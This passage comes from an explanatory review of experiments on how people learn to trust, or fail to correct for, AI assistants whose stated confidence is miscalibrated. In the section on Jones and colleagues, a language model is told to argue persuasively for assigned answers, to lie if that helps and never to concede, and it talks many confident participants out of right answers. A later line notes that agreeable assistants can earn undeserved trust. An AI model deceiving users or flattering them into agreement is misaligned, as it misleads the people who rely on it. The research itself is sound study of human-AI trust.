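The current confidence figure was enough to predict most judgements, and adding a summary of the person's history gained only one percentage point. For bets, the current figure was of little use, and adding the history cut the error by almost a third. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that the history of interaction is key to predicting trust. But part of that history is habit. The most useful predictor was the person's own average bet so far, and a model given that average can predict the bets of someone who habitually bets 10 cents without any information about how the AI has performed.

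Better evidence that the AI's performance mattered comes from the model that took the whole sequence as input. This model was a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal summary and updates it after each answer. The summary changed most sharply around the miscalibrated answers, and more for confident errors than for hedged correct answers.

### How slow was the recovery?

Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that trust did not recover even after a long series of calibrated answers. The averages offer some support for this. The gap between the control group and the five-error group was 1.2 cents up to the fortieth answer and 1.5 cents after it. Kahr and colleagues, by contrast, saw trust recover soon after an error in their legal cases, but those errors did not occur in runs of five.

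The game took an average of 6.7 minutes, or just under seven seconds per answer, so the recovery period of 45 answers after the errors lasted only about five minutes. The researchers note that people often use a search engine in bursts, and that the time between bursts might dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust. Their participants had no such breaks. They also knew they were being observed, played for money rather than looking for information as a real user would, and learned the truth immediately after every bet.

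The rules that generated the answers create a further difficulty. Stated confidence never exceeded 85% in calibrated answers but could be anywhere from 70% to 100% in confident errors, so about half of the errors showed a confidence above the range participants were used to. Only about one participant in 32 would have seen five errors that all stayed within that range.

The true proportion may be even higher. In two participants' records from the released data, which Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as slightly edited, none of the 54 calibrated right answers had a stated confidence above 80%. If the ceiling had been 85%, the chance of that would be less than one in a thousand. With a ceiling of 80%, two-thirds of the errors would have shown an unfamiliar confidence level.

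The following is an inference from the researchers' published rules, and they do not discuss it. A participant could reasonably have concluded that the AI's confidence figures were reliable except when they were very high. Nothing later in the game would have contradicted this, because the AI never again gave an answer above 85%. The experiment therefore could not test whether people regain trust in answers given at 95% confidence after being misled by one. A real assistant that made five such errors would go on giving answers at 95%, and if most were right, its user could learn that.

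The experiment did find that people became more cautious about answers with lower, mostly familiar confidence figures. This makes the lasting drop more surprising in one way, because a participant who blamed only the very high figures had no reason to bet less on an answer at 60%. Figures at that level had never been misleading. The unfamiliar figures may have made the errors look like a breakdown of the whole system. They could equally have made the errors easier to dismiss as a special case, and in that case errors at ordinary confidence levels would do more lasting harm than these did. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

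Some of the caution was also justified. The remaining errors, two or three per participant on average, came with confidence figures between 70% and 85%, a range where the control group never saw a wrong answer. By the end of the game, a typical participant in the five-error group had also seen about 14 right answers in that range, so about 85% were right, compared with 100% for the control group. Someone who kept an accurate count would still be somewhat less sure of these answers than a control participant, however long the good run lasted. To measure whether people recover too slowly, an experimenter would have to compare their bets with what the answers they had seen justified, and use the full range of confidence figures before, during and after the errors.

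### From maths to trivia

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether an assistant's confident errors on one type of question make people doubt it on another. Two more groups of 31 people each saw a mixture of invented trivia and maths questions, labelled by type. All the confident errors were in maths for one group and in trivia for the other.

In the interrupted time series analysis, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type of question with the errors. They fell a little over half as much, by 0.53 cents, on the other type, where the AI had done nothing unusual. Average bets were 5.0 cents on the affected type and 5.4 cents on the unaffected type. Participants distinguished between the two types to some extent, but the labels helped them do so, and the researchers acknowledge that topics are less clearly separated in ordinary use.

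Some people adapted much faster than average. One participant in the *trust intervention* data lost 8 cents on a maths answer given with 72% confidence and 10 cents on the next, given with 94%. After those two errors, they treated high confidence as a sign that the answer was wrong. They rejected three more maths answers, given with 82%, 86% and 93% confidence, and won all three bets. They then lost a bet by rejecting a correct trivia answer too, but by the twentieth answer they were again betting the full 10 cents, and they soon did so on maths as well.

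Expectations also carry over between tasks that differ much more than two kinds of quiz question. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between them. When participants' estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

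Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task, which is too strict as a general standard. If assistants that are bad at maths also tend to be bad at trivia, an error in one is some evidence about the other, and a sensible user should carry over part of the lesson. How much they should carry over depends on how closely the assistant's abilities are related, which users can rarely know. Participants in the betting game had no way to know it, so it is hard to say whether a spread of a little over half was too much or too little.

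Carrying expectations over causes problems when they are wrong, because people are slow to correct them. Within each task, participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. This would help explain why bets stayed low through 45 good answers. It does not explain why five bad answers had lowered them so quickly, since someone equally slow to learn from every outcome should also have lost trust slowly.

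## Learning to correct for an AI that states too much or too little confidence

The AI in the betting game went wrong for a few answers and then returned to normal. An AI can also have a constant fault, such as stating 90% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time. A user who knows about this fault can correct for it by reading 90% as 70%. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people learn to make this kind of correction from experience. In the experiment, 200 people each saw 50 answers from a simulated AI whose stated confidence followed one of four patterns.

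### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. The AI then guessed which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately whether their judgement was correct. They earned a cent for each correct judgement, and the median participant finished in about nine minutes.

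Watching the dots didn't help participants, because there were equal numbers of each colour. The AI was right half the time in every pattern, so someone who always accepted its answers, or always rejected them, would score about 50%. To do better, participants had to learn how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. The typical confidence figures below are medians implied by the published settings.

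| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Best rule | Judged correctly, first ten rounds | Judged correctly, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 73% | 27% | accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| **Overconfident** | 88% | 50% | accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| **Underconfident** | 50% | 12% | accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| **Reversed** | 27% | 73% | accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

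The confidence figures for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, so someone who knew the best rule would have judged about 97% of answers correctly. Even the standard AI, like the one in the betting game, was therefore not calibrated in the usual sense. The settings imply that when it stated 60% confidence, it was right about 96% of the time.

All four groups improved. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. By then they were doing as well as people with the standard AI. Consistent overconfidence or underconfidence did little harm once people had seen enough outcomes.

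The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. Participants began below 50% accuracy because they assumed that a more confident answer was more likely to be right. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. By that standard, 44% of people in the reversed group did not learn, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

### A formula for trust and sensitivity

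Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that tracks two quantities for each person, baseline trust and confidence sensitivity. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which gives log-odds of 2.2. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 10% has log-odds of −2.2. A person's belief in an answer is given by:

log-odds of *v* = *b* + *w* × log-odds of *c*

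Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence, *v* is perceived accuracy (how likely the person thinks the answer is to be right), *b* is baseline trust, and *w* is confidence sensitivity. At a stated confidence of 50%, the last term is zero, so *v* depends only on *b*. Someone who took every figure at face value would have a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. If *w* is zero, the stated confidence makes no difference, and if it is negative, the person believes confident answers less than hesitant ones.

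The researchers estimated these values from people's choices. On average, participants started with a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69. They therefore gave an answer stated with 90% confidence about an 89% chance of being right. They rated less confident answers as more likely to be right than the AI's stated confidence, giving a 65% chance to an answer at 50% and a 29% chance to one at 10%.

After each outcome, both values change in proportion to the prediction error, *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

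new *b* = *b* + α_b × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + α_w × (*g* − *v*) × log-odds of *c*

This is a form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from a 1972 theory of Pavlovian conditioning. The more an outcome surprises someone, the more it changes their beliefs. The learning rates α_b and α_w, which lie between 0 and 1, scale the change. The last term of the second formula makes the effect on *w* depend on the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence lowers *w*, but one given with 10% confidence raises it, because the low confidence was warranted. An answer given with 50% confidence leaves *w* unchanged whether it is right or wrong.

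Each person has separate learning rates for right and wrong answers, and in two of the groups these differed greatly:

| Learning rate | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline trust, overconfident AI** | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| **Confidence sensitivity, overconfident AI** | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| **Baseline trust, underconfident AI** | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| **Confidence sensitivity, underconfident AI** | 0.04 | 0.49 |

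Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that best show the AI's over- or underconfidence. For example, an overconfident AI's errors quickly lower baseline trust. This conclusion is plausible for baseline trust, but the very low learning rates for sensitivity (*w*) may have a simpler explanation. The overconfident AI's wrong answers and the underconfident AI's right answers both had stated confidence around 50%. Outcomes at that level barely change *w* at any learning rate, so the rate is hard to estimate from people's choices.

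### One error and one right answer

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the average starting values and the overconfident group's learning rates to illustrate the effect of a single error.

Suppose the AI gives a wrong answer at 90% confidence. The person had given it an 89% chance of being right, so the prediction error is −0.89. Baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.89, from 0.60 to 0.19. Sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.2, from 0.69 to 0.59. If the next answer is also at 90% confidence and is right, the prediction error is 0.18, which is smaller because the person still expected the answer to be right. The same formulas then give the last row of this table.

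| | *b* | *w* | Belief in the next answer at 90% | Belief in the next answer at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 0.60 | 0.69 | 89% | 65% |
| **After one error at 90%** | 0.19 | 0.59 | 82% | 55% |
| **After one right answer at 90%** | 0.24 | 0.81 | 88% | 56% |

The error lowers belief in the AI's uncertain answers more than belief in its confident ones. A single right answer at 90% confidence then almost restores belief in the confident answers but does very little for the uncertain ones, because it mostly raises *w*, which has no effect at 50%.

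If the AI kept giving right answers with 90% confidence, it would take more than 90 of them to bring the user's belief in an answer given with 50% confidence back to its starting level, because each right answer would surprise her less than the last. Three right answers given with 50% confidence would have the same effect. A user who has been misled by a confident answer may therefore need to see some of the assistant's less confident answers turn out right, but she may never find out that they did if she now ignores them.

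In this model, an error lowers the user's belief in later answers less if the AI expressed doubt, but only to the extent that the user believed the doubt. An error stated with 90% confidence lowers belief in the next answer stated with 50% confidence by ten points, an error stated with 50% confidence lowers it by seven, and one stated with 10% confidence lowers it by three. If users barely believe a hedge, as in the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, it does little to reduce this loss.

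The overconfident group did not see errors as confident as the 90% one in the example. Under the published settings, fewer than one in 3,000 of the errors their AI made came with a confidence of 90% or more. Errors at 70% were fairly common, and the formulas give them a similar effect. After one, belief in an answer the AI states at 90% falls to 84%, and belief in an answer it states at 50% falls to 56%. But the experiment did not directly measure how this group would react to a very confident error.

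The model also describes only whether people judge an answer to be right, not how much they would bet on that judgement, so it could not explain why bets stayed low in the betting game.

### How the confidence figure gained influence

With the standard, overconfident and underconfident AIs, confidence sensitivity rose from about 0.5 at the first answer to about 2.8 at the fiftieth. As a result, in the standard group, the average person's belief in an answer the AI gave with 70% confidence rose from about 74% to 93%, while belief in an answer given with 30% confidence fell from about 55% to 11%. People were slightly inclined to accept low-confidence answers at first, but after seeing such answers repeatedly turn out to be wrong, they usually rejected them.

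Baseline trust moved in the direction needed to correct for each AI, falling from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident one and rising from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Based on the average starting values, people were initially inclined to accept any answer the AI gave with more than about 30% confidence. With the overconfident AI, this threshold rose to about 66% by the end. This large correction was still not quite enough. By the model's estimate, people ended up believing that an answer given with 70% confidence had about a 62% chance of being right, when only about a quarter of such answers were right.

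In the reversed group, average sensitivity fell from 0.59 to −1.2, but this average combines two subgroups. Learners ended at −2.15, so they had come to treat high confidence as a bad sign. Non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had stopped trusting the confidence figure but had not discovered that they could use it in reverse. The label "non-learners" slightly understates what they learned, since ignoring a misleading signal is better than following it. The two subgroups had similar learning rates for baseline trust, but after an error the learning rate for sensitivity was 0.50 among learners and 0.015 among non-learners.

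People used the confidence figure much more than they had at the start, but even a sensitivity of 2.8 was only about a third of the ideal. In log-odds, the average confidence for right answers was 2 units above the average for wrong ones, and each set had a standard deviation of 0.5. For two bell curves of equal width, the ideal sensitivity, *w*, is the distance between the averages divided by the square of the standard deviation, or 2/0.25 = 8.

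Some of this shortfall may come from the model, which assumes that someone who gives an answer an 80% chance of being right will accept it 80% of the time. A person who always accepts answers they think are probably right would accept it every time, and a distracted person might accept it less often. The estimate of *w* therefore depends on both how strongly people believed the figure and how consistently they acted on it, so its rise over 50 answers could partly reflect more consistent choices. The model correctly predicted people's choices on 75% of trials, so it leaves a good deal of their behaviour unexplained.

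### When nobody reveals the right answer

People are much worse at noticing miscalibration when they don't get feedback. In two experiments with 252 people, an AI helped participants identify photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

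In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 photographs without learning which answers were right, then worked through 30 more. Most could not tell whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and they tended to treat its stated confidence as accurate. Overconfidence led them to accept more of the AI's wrong answers, and underconfidence led them to reject more of its right ones.

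Without feedback, participants could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. By a rough calculation that assumes their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would agree with an AI that was right 70% of the time on about 51% of photographs, and with one that was right 80% of the time on about 56%. Over ten practice photographs, the expected number of agreements would differ by only about 0.5. Someone who saw an average confidence of 80% therefore had almost no way to discover that the true accuracy was 70%.

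In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found that people were similarly ready to follow an AI's stated confidence. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. On eight puzzles, the AI expressed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it did the reverse, and on the other five it expressed medium confidence.

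The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with good labels but by only 2 points on those with bad labels. When the AI was right but expressed low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it. Their odds of keeping it were about six times their odds of switching to the right answer. When the AI was right and expressed high confidence, their odds of keeping the wrong answer were about half their odds of switching.

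These results show how strongly people respond to a label, but they are weak evidence that people cannot learn to correct for a bad one. High labels went with correct advice, and low labels with incorrect advice, in only 8 of 15 cases, so participants would have done best to ignore them. They had little chance of discovering this because the procedure did not include telling them the right answers. Participants did rate advice with well-matched labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they may have sensed the mismatch in the other cases. But everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so the difference could have come from the puzzles.

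### Telling people that the AI is miscalibrated

Users who can't discover a fault for themselves could be told about it. In the practice phase of the second city-photo experiment, participants read that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, got feedback on each of the ten practice photographs, and then learned the AI's overall accuracy. As before, they got no feedback on the 30 photographs that followed.

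Most participants now recognized the fault, but recognizing it did not help them make better decisions. People warned about the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers than similar people in the first experiment, but they also rejected more of its right ones. They gained 8 percentage points from its advice, which was not significantly different from the gain in the first experiment. People with a well-calibrated AI gained 12.5 points.

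Participants who were warned that their AI was miscalibrated also trusted its answers less than participants with the well-calibrated AI did, even though all the AIs were equally accurate. In the terms of the learning model, they lowered their baseline trust when they only needed to adjust how they read the confidence figures. This was most clearly a mistake with the underconfident AI, whose answers were right more often than its figures suggested. Participants took its advice 45% of the time, compared with 59% for the well-calibrated AI.

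The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Anyone who applied the example literally would have corrected too much. This can't explain why participants distrusted the underconfident AI, because the example in its description was an AI that states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which should have led them to trust it more. They may have taken "unconfident" as a criticism of the AI's ability.

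The ten practice outcomes could do little to correct such impressions. An AI that is 70% accurate is only about 1.3 times as likely to get seven out of ten answers right as one that is 80% accurate. The experiment also introduced the warning and the feedback together, so their individual effects cannot be separated.

### Feedback without learning

People do not always learn to correct for misstated confidence, even with plenty of feedback. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched two advisers guess which of two images showed a particular alien. Participants believed the simulated advisers were other people. Each adviser rated their confidence on a scale from "I don't know" to "Definitely", and participants then saw the right answer. They watched 120 rounds, with a summary of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence after every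 30.

Participants then made 60 bets without feedback. They could not see the images and had to choose between two advisers who disagreed. In one comparison, both advisers were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other stated about 15 points too little confidence. Someone who had learned this would add 15 points to the underconfident adviser's stated confidence before comparing the two. Participants instead favoured the calibrated adviser, as if they had added about four points to that adviser's confidence.

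When the other adviser was *over*confident by the same amount, participants on average sided with whoever sounded surer and did not clearly correct for the bias. In a control test with equally confident advisers, they favoured the more accurate one by about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. So they had learned how often each adviser was right, but did not use what they had seen to correct each adviser's stated confidence.

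When asked whom they would like to work with again, 90% of participants in the control test chose the more accurate adviser. When two advisers were equally accurate, 77% preferred the calibrated one to the underconfident one. A slight majority (60%) preferred the overconfident adviser to the calibrated one, but this could easily have been chance.

Participants learned to correct an AI's confidence in one experiment but not a person's in the other, though differences between the tasks alone could account for these results. In the dots experiment, participants committed to a judgement before every outcome and lost a one-cent bonus if they were wrong. Stanciu and Fiser's participants mostly watched, answering only occasional questions to check their attention, and had no feedback once they began to bet.

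The task with the two advisers was also harder to learn. In the dots experiment, participants could do well by finding a single cutoff, such as "accept above 75%", because answers above it were nearly always right and answers below it nearly always wrong. With the two advisers, accuracy rose only gradually with confidence, so no cutoff separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants had to estimate each adviser's bias and then compare the corrected figures. Their success in the dots experiment is good evidence that people can learn a cutoff, but weaker evidence that they can turn a misleading percentage into an accurate one.

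The task is more complicated still when people have an opinion of their own. Participants in the dots experiment had no useful knowledge to set against the AI's answer, while people in the photo and puzzle experiments had already given their own answers. People can find it hard to abandon a first answer even with feedback. Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation* summarizes six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings with an AI's help over three sessions. As they saw how accurate they and the AI had been, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's and became more accurate. But their final answers still leaned towards their own first estimates, even though those who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors.

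A user's own judgement can also be less independent than it seems. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI stated. Someone who feels surer because the AI sounded sure may then take that feeling as a sign that the AI is right.

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can correct for miscalibration, developers might be able to tolerate more of it in return for other benefits, such as better accuracy. That would be a reasonable trade for users who see the outcome of every answer and whose assistant stays miscalibrated in the same way. It is less attractive for someone like the renovator. Each participant in the dots experiment saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. At four errors every two months, the renovator would need just over a year to see as many, even if she checked every answer and no update changed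 the assistant.

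## Conversations with an assistant that is always right or always wrong

The simulated AIs in the betting game and the dots experiment gave only an answer and a percentage. A chatbot can also explain its answer and reply to objections, which might expose its mistakes or persuade users to accept them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments on this, in which 934 people received advice.

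### Four conversations and a fifth

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside an accelerating car. The researchers had chosen questions that many people get wrong, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

Most participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered them again. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, to lie if that helped, and never to change sides. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers measured reliance by counting how many people switched to the adviser's answer.

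1. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about.
2. In the second, 128 students did the same without learning the right answers.
3. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Some talked to the model, while others saw only a hint, a one-line message stating an answer without reasons. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong about it.
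4. In the fourth, 263 American adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. They had been about 90% confident in their answer to the fifth question.

In the first, second and fourth experiments, the adviser was right about the fifth question roughly half the time, whatever its earlier record.

| Switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
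|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: language model** | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **2: language model** | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **3: language model** | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| **3: language model** | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| **3: hint** | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| **3: hint** | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| **4: language model** | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| **4: another participant** | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### What feedback changed

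Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a model that had been wrong four times was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the third, the always-wrong model was slightly more persuasive (48% against 38%), but that difference could easily be chance (p = .35). With feedback, people followed the model with the good record 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%.

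The model was wrong in the fifth conversation, so 67% of these people gave up a right answer that they had been almost certain of. The model's four earlier right answers had made this error more harmful. In ordinary use, an assistant with a good record will usually be right the next time too, so trusting it usually helps. But when it makes a confident error, its most experienced users may be the least likely to catch it.

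A bad record did not stop people from relying on a model either. In the first experiment, 61% of people switched to the answer of a model they had just seen fail four times. Because participants were so unsure of their own answers, Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, most participants took the always-wrong model's advice despite rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right model.

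Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. After four right answers, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. In the second experiment, reliance without feedback did not steadily rise or fall over the conversations.

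There is good evidence that reliance falls only when people learn of errors, but the evidence that it cannot rise is weaker because reliance that starts above 80% has little room to grow. The third experiment left more room. When the assistant had a good record, reliance was 67% with feedback and 38% without it. When the record was bad, reliance was 21% with feedback and 48% without it. Jones and colleagues do not report tests of these differences, but a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that neither is likely to be due to chance. Part of the rise with a good record may reflect self-doubt, since feedback also showed these participants that two of the four answers they had been surest of were wrong.

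### Hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, conversations were far more persuasive than bare hints: people switched 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after a hint. A good record increased switching in both cases. The increase in percentage points was larger for conversations, but the odds of switching rose by a similar factor, and the researchers' main test found no reliable difference (p = .57). People may therefore simply learn from feedback that the source tends to be right. The model's arguments then add to its influence whether or not they are sound.

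In the fourth experiment, participants went with a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures cover all five questions, including those on which the adviser and participant agreed from the start. When they disagreed in the first conversation, the gap was wider, at 83% against 50%. A perfect record raised the language model's rate on the fifth question from 55% to 90%. The increase for human advisers, from 45% to 51%, could be due to chance.

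The human advisers were other participants rather than experts. The researchers had told them to argue for a randomly chosen answer, which in 48% of cases was the opposite of the one they had given themselves. Even when they were defending the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% for the model. One told a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A listener might therefore have little reason to be impressed by such an adviser, even after learning that the adviser had been right four times.

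Participants did not know in advance whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Nearly all of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly. About half of those who talked to a person thought it was an AI, but they were no easier or harder to persuade than the rest. The difference in persuasion therefore probably came from the messages themselves.

### Track records without hedges

Jones and colleagues did not vary how confident the model sounded. They classified the conversations by 14 features, including flattery, mathematics and appeals to authority, but not hedging. The model had to argue one side as persuasively as it could, so most of its errors were probably closer to confident than hedged. The experiments cannot show whether an assistant that hedged its wrong answers would have kept more trust, or whether it would have deserved that trust.

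The closest the model came to hedging was retracting the answer it was assigned to defend, which it did in 4% of conversations. People who had disagreed with the model adopted the assigned answer only 8% of the time when it retracted, compared with 71% when it didn't. People evidently notice when an assistant backs down. But a retraction is much stronger than "I'm not sure", and almost all the retractions happened when the model was defending a false answer, often one that was hard to defend.

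The results bear indirectly on hedges. To learn how much to trust a hedged answer, a user has to notice that hedged answers are wrong more often than others. If she can't distinguish an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong, she is unlikely to notice a difference between 90% and 70% accuracy. This inference is limited because participants earned nothing extra for right answers and had only five short conversations in a single session. They also faced deliberate deception, which they could not tell apart from honest error. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong model rated the two explanations almost equally likely, at 5.9 and 5.7 out of 7.

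### Judging an adviser by agreement

Other experiments have found that people can learn who is reliable without seeing the right answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020), 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. They gave an answer and their confidence in it, heard recorded advice from an adviser shown in a photograph, and then gave a final answer. The difficulty was adjusted automatically so that they were right about 71% of the time on their own.

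Over 500 rounds, each participant met four advisers. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, one adviser was always right after saying "I'm sure" and less often right after "I think", while the other used these phrases without regard to accuracy. All four said "I'm sure" equally often.

Half of the participants received feedback after each round. Overall, people were more influenced by accurate advisers and by those whose expressed confidence matched their accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, but with 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit of feedback. In the group without feedback, both effects on decisions were significant on their own, while the effects on questionnaire ratings fell just short of significance. This shows that people can learn something about how accurate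 advisers are, and even about how well their confidence matches their accuracy, without being told who was right.

Pescetelli and Yeung explain this with what they call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. The renovator uses her own confident judgements in place of the electrician's corrections. Suppose she is 90% sure which of two walls is load-bearing. If her assistant agrees, she can treat its answer as 90% likely to be right. If it disagrees, she can put that likelihood at 10% and trust the assistant less next time. When she is only 55% sure, the figures are 55% and 45%, so she learns almost nothing about the assistant.

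The same habit affects how people use machine predictions. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The researchers chose the first 20 cases because people felt sure about them. On these cases, a model's predictions matched most people's answers 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. Its accuracy was 70% in every group, and nobody received feedback. The next ten cases were harder, and the model made identical predictions for everyone. People whose earlier answers it had matched more often relied on it more and believed it was more accurate.

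In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin gave participants a single figure for the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, without feedback on individual answers. After that, the model's accuracy mattered, and its earlier agreement with participants no longer had a clear effect.

### When the user knows too little

Agreement is a useful clue only if the user is usually right. Let *a* be the user's accuracy and *b* the assistant's. If each question has two possible answers and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

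rate of agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

This rearranges to (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *b*. The factor 2*a* − 1 determines how much the assistant's accuracy affects the rate of agreement, and it is zero when the user is only guessing.

| User's accuracy | Agreement with an assistant that is right 95% of the time | Agreement with one that is right 60% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
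| **100%** | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| **90%** | 86% | 58% | 28 points |
| **70%** | 68% | 54% | 14 points |
| **55%** | 54.5% | 51% | 3.5 points |
| **50%** | 50% | 50% | none |

Concentrating on confident answers helps when they are more likely to be right, because the user then moves up the table. It helped in the dots task. It would hardly have helped with the questions that Jones and colleagues used. Their participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, which puts those answers close to the bottom of the table.

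In the second and third experiments, the researchers based the first four conversations on four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right model agreed with the correct answers and disagreed with the incorrect ones. The always-wrong model did the opposite. Each model therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so someone who judged them by agreement should have rated them about equally.

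The agreement-in-confidence heuristic therefore predicts this lack of learning without feedback. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have blocked the heuristic. Their results are a good guide to subjects where users' intuitions are unreliable, but they do not show that experts would be equally unable to learn without feedback in their own fields.

Participants showed some signs of noticing the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-right model persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, and the always-wrong model only 53%. Participants also said afterwards that the always-wrong model had made more mistakes. Yet they followed it just as readily on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

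Agreement can also mislead when an adviser shares the user's mistakes. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, some advisers agreed with participants 80% of the time and others 60%, independently of how accurate they were. Without feedback, participants rated the advisers who agreed more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. Accuracy did affect participants' decisions, but less than agreement did. In the third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate, but one tended to agree when the participant was already sure. That adviser had the most influence without feedback and the least with it, although not every comparison was statistically reliable.

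People may even seek out agreement. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which 360 people chose which of two advisers to hear from. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, people who had received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely. An AI assistant that tends to agree with its users could therefore gain an undeserved reputation for accuracy.

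### How many answers a user has to check

The renovator could avoid these problems by checking answers against an outside source. But the better an assistant is, the more answers she has to check to find out exactly how good it is.

Suppose her assistant states 99% confidence in its answers, but only 95% of them are right. As in the peeling paint example, each answer changes her odds that the true rate is 95% rather than 99%. An error multiplies those odds by five (5%/1%), and a right answer multiplies them by about 0.96 (95%/99%). She starts at even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1.

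Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the *nat*, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An error adds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, in favour of 95%, and a right answer takes away 0.041. Since 95% of the answers are right and 5% are wrong, the average is:

evidence per checked answer = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) = 0.041 nats

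Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. The average number of checked answers she needs is therefore:

ln 20 / 0.041 ≈ 73

This calculation comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised for deciding between two hypotheses as observations arrive. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, no other sequential test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average when one of the two hypotheses is true. A more sophisticated method would therefore not save her much work.

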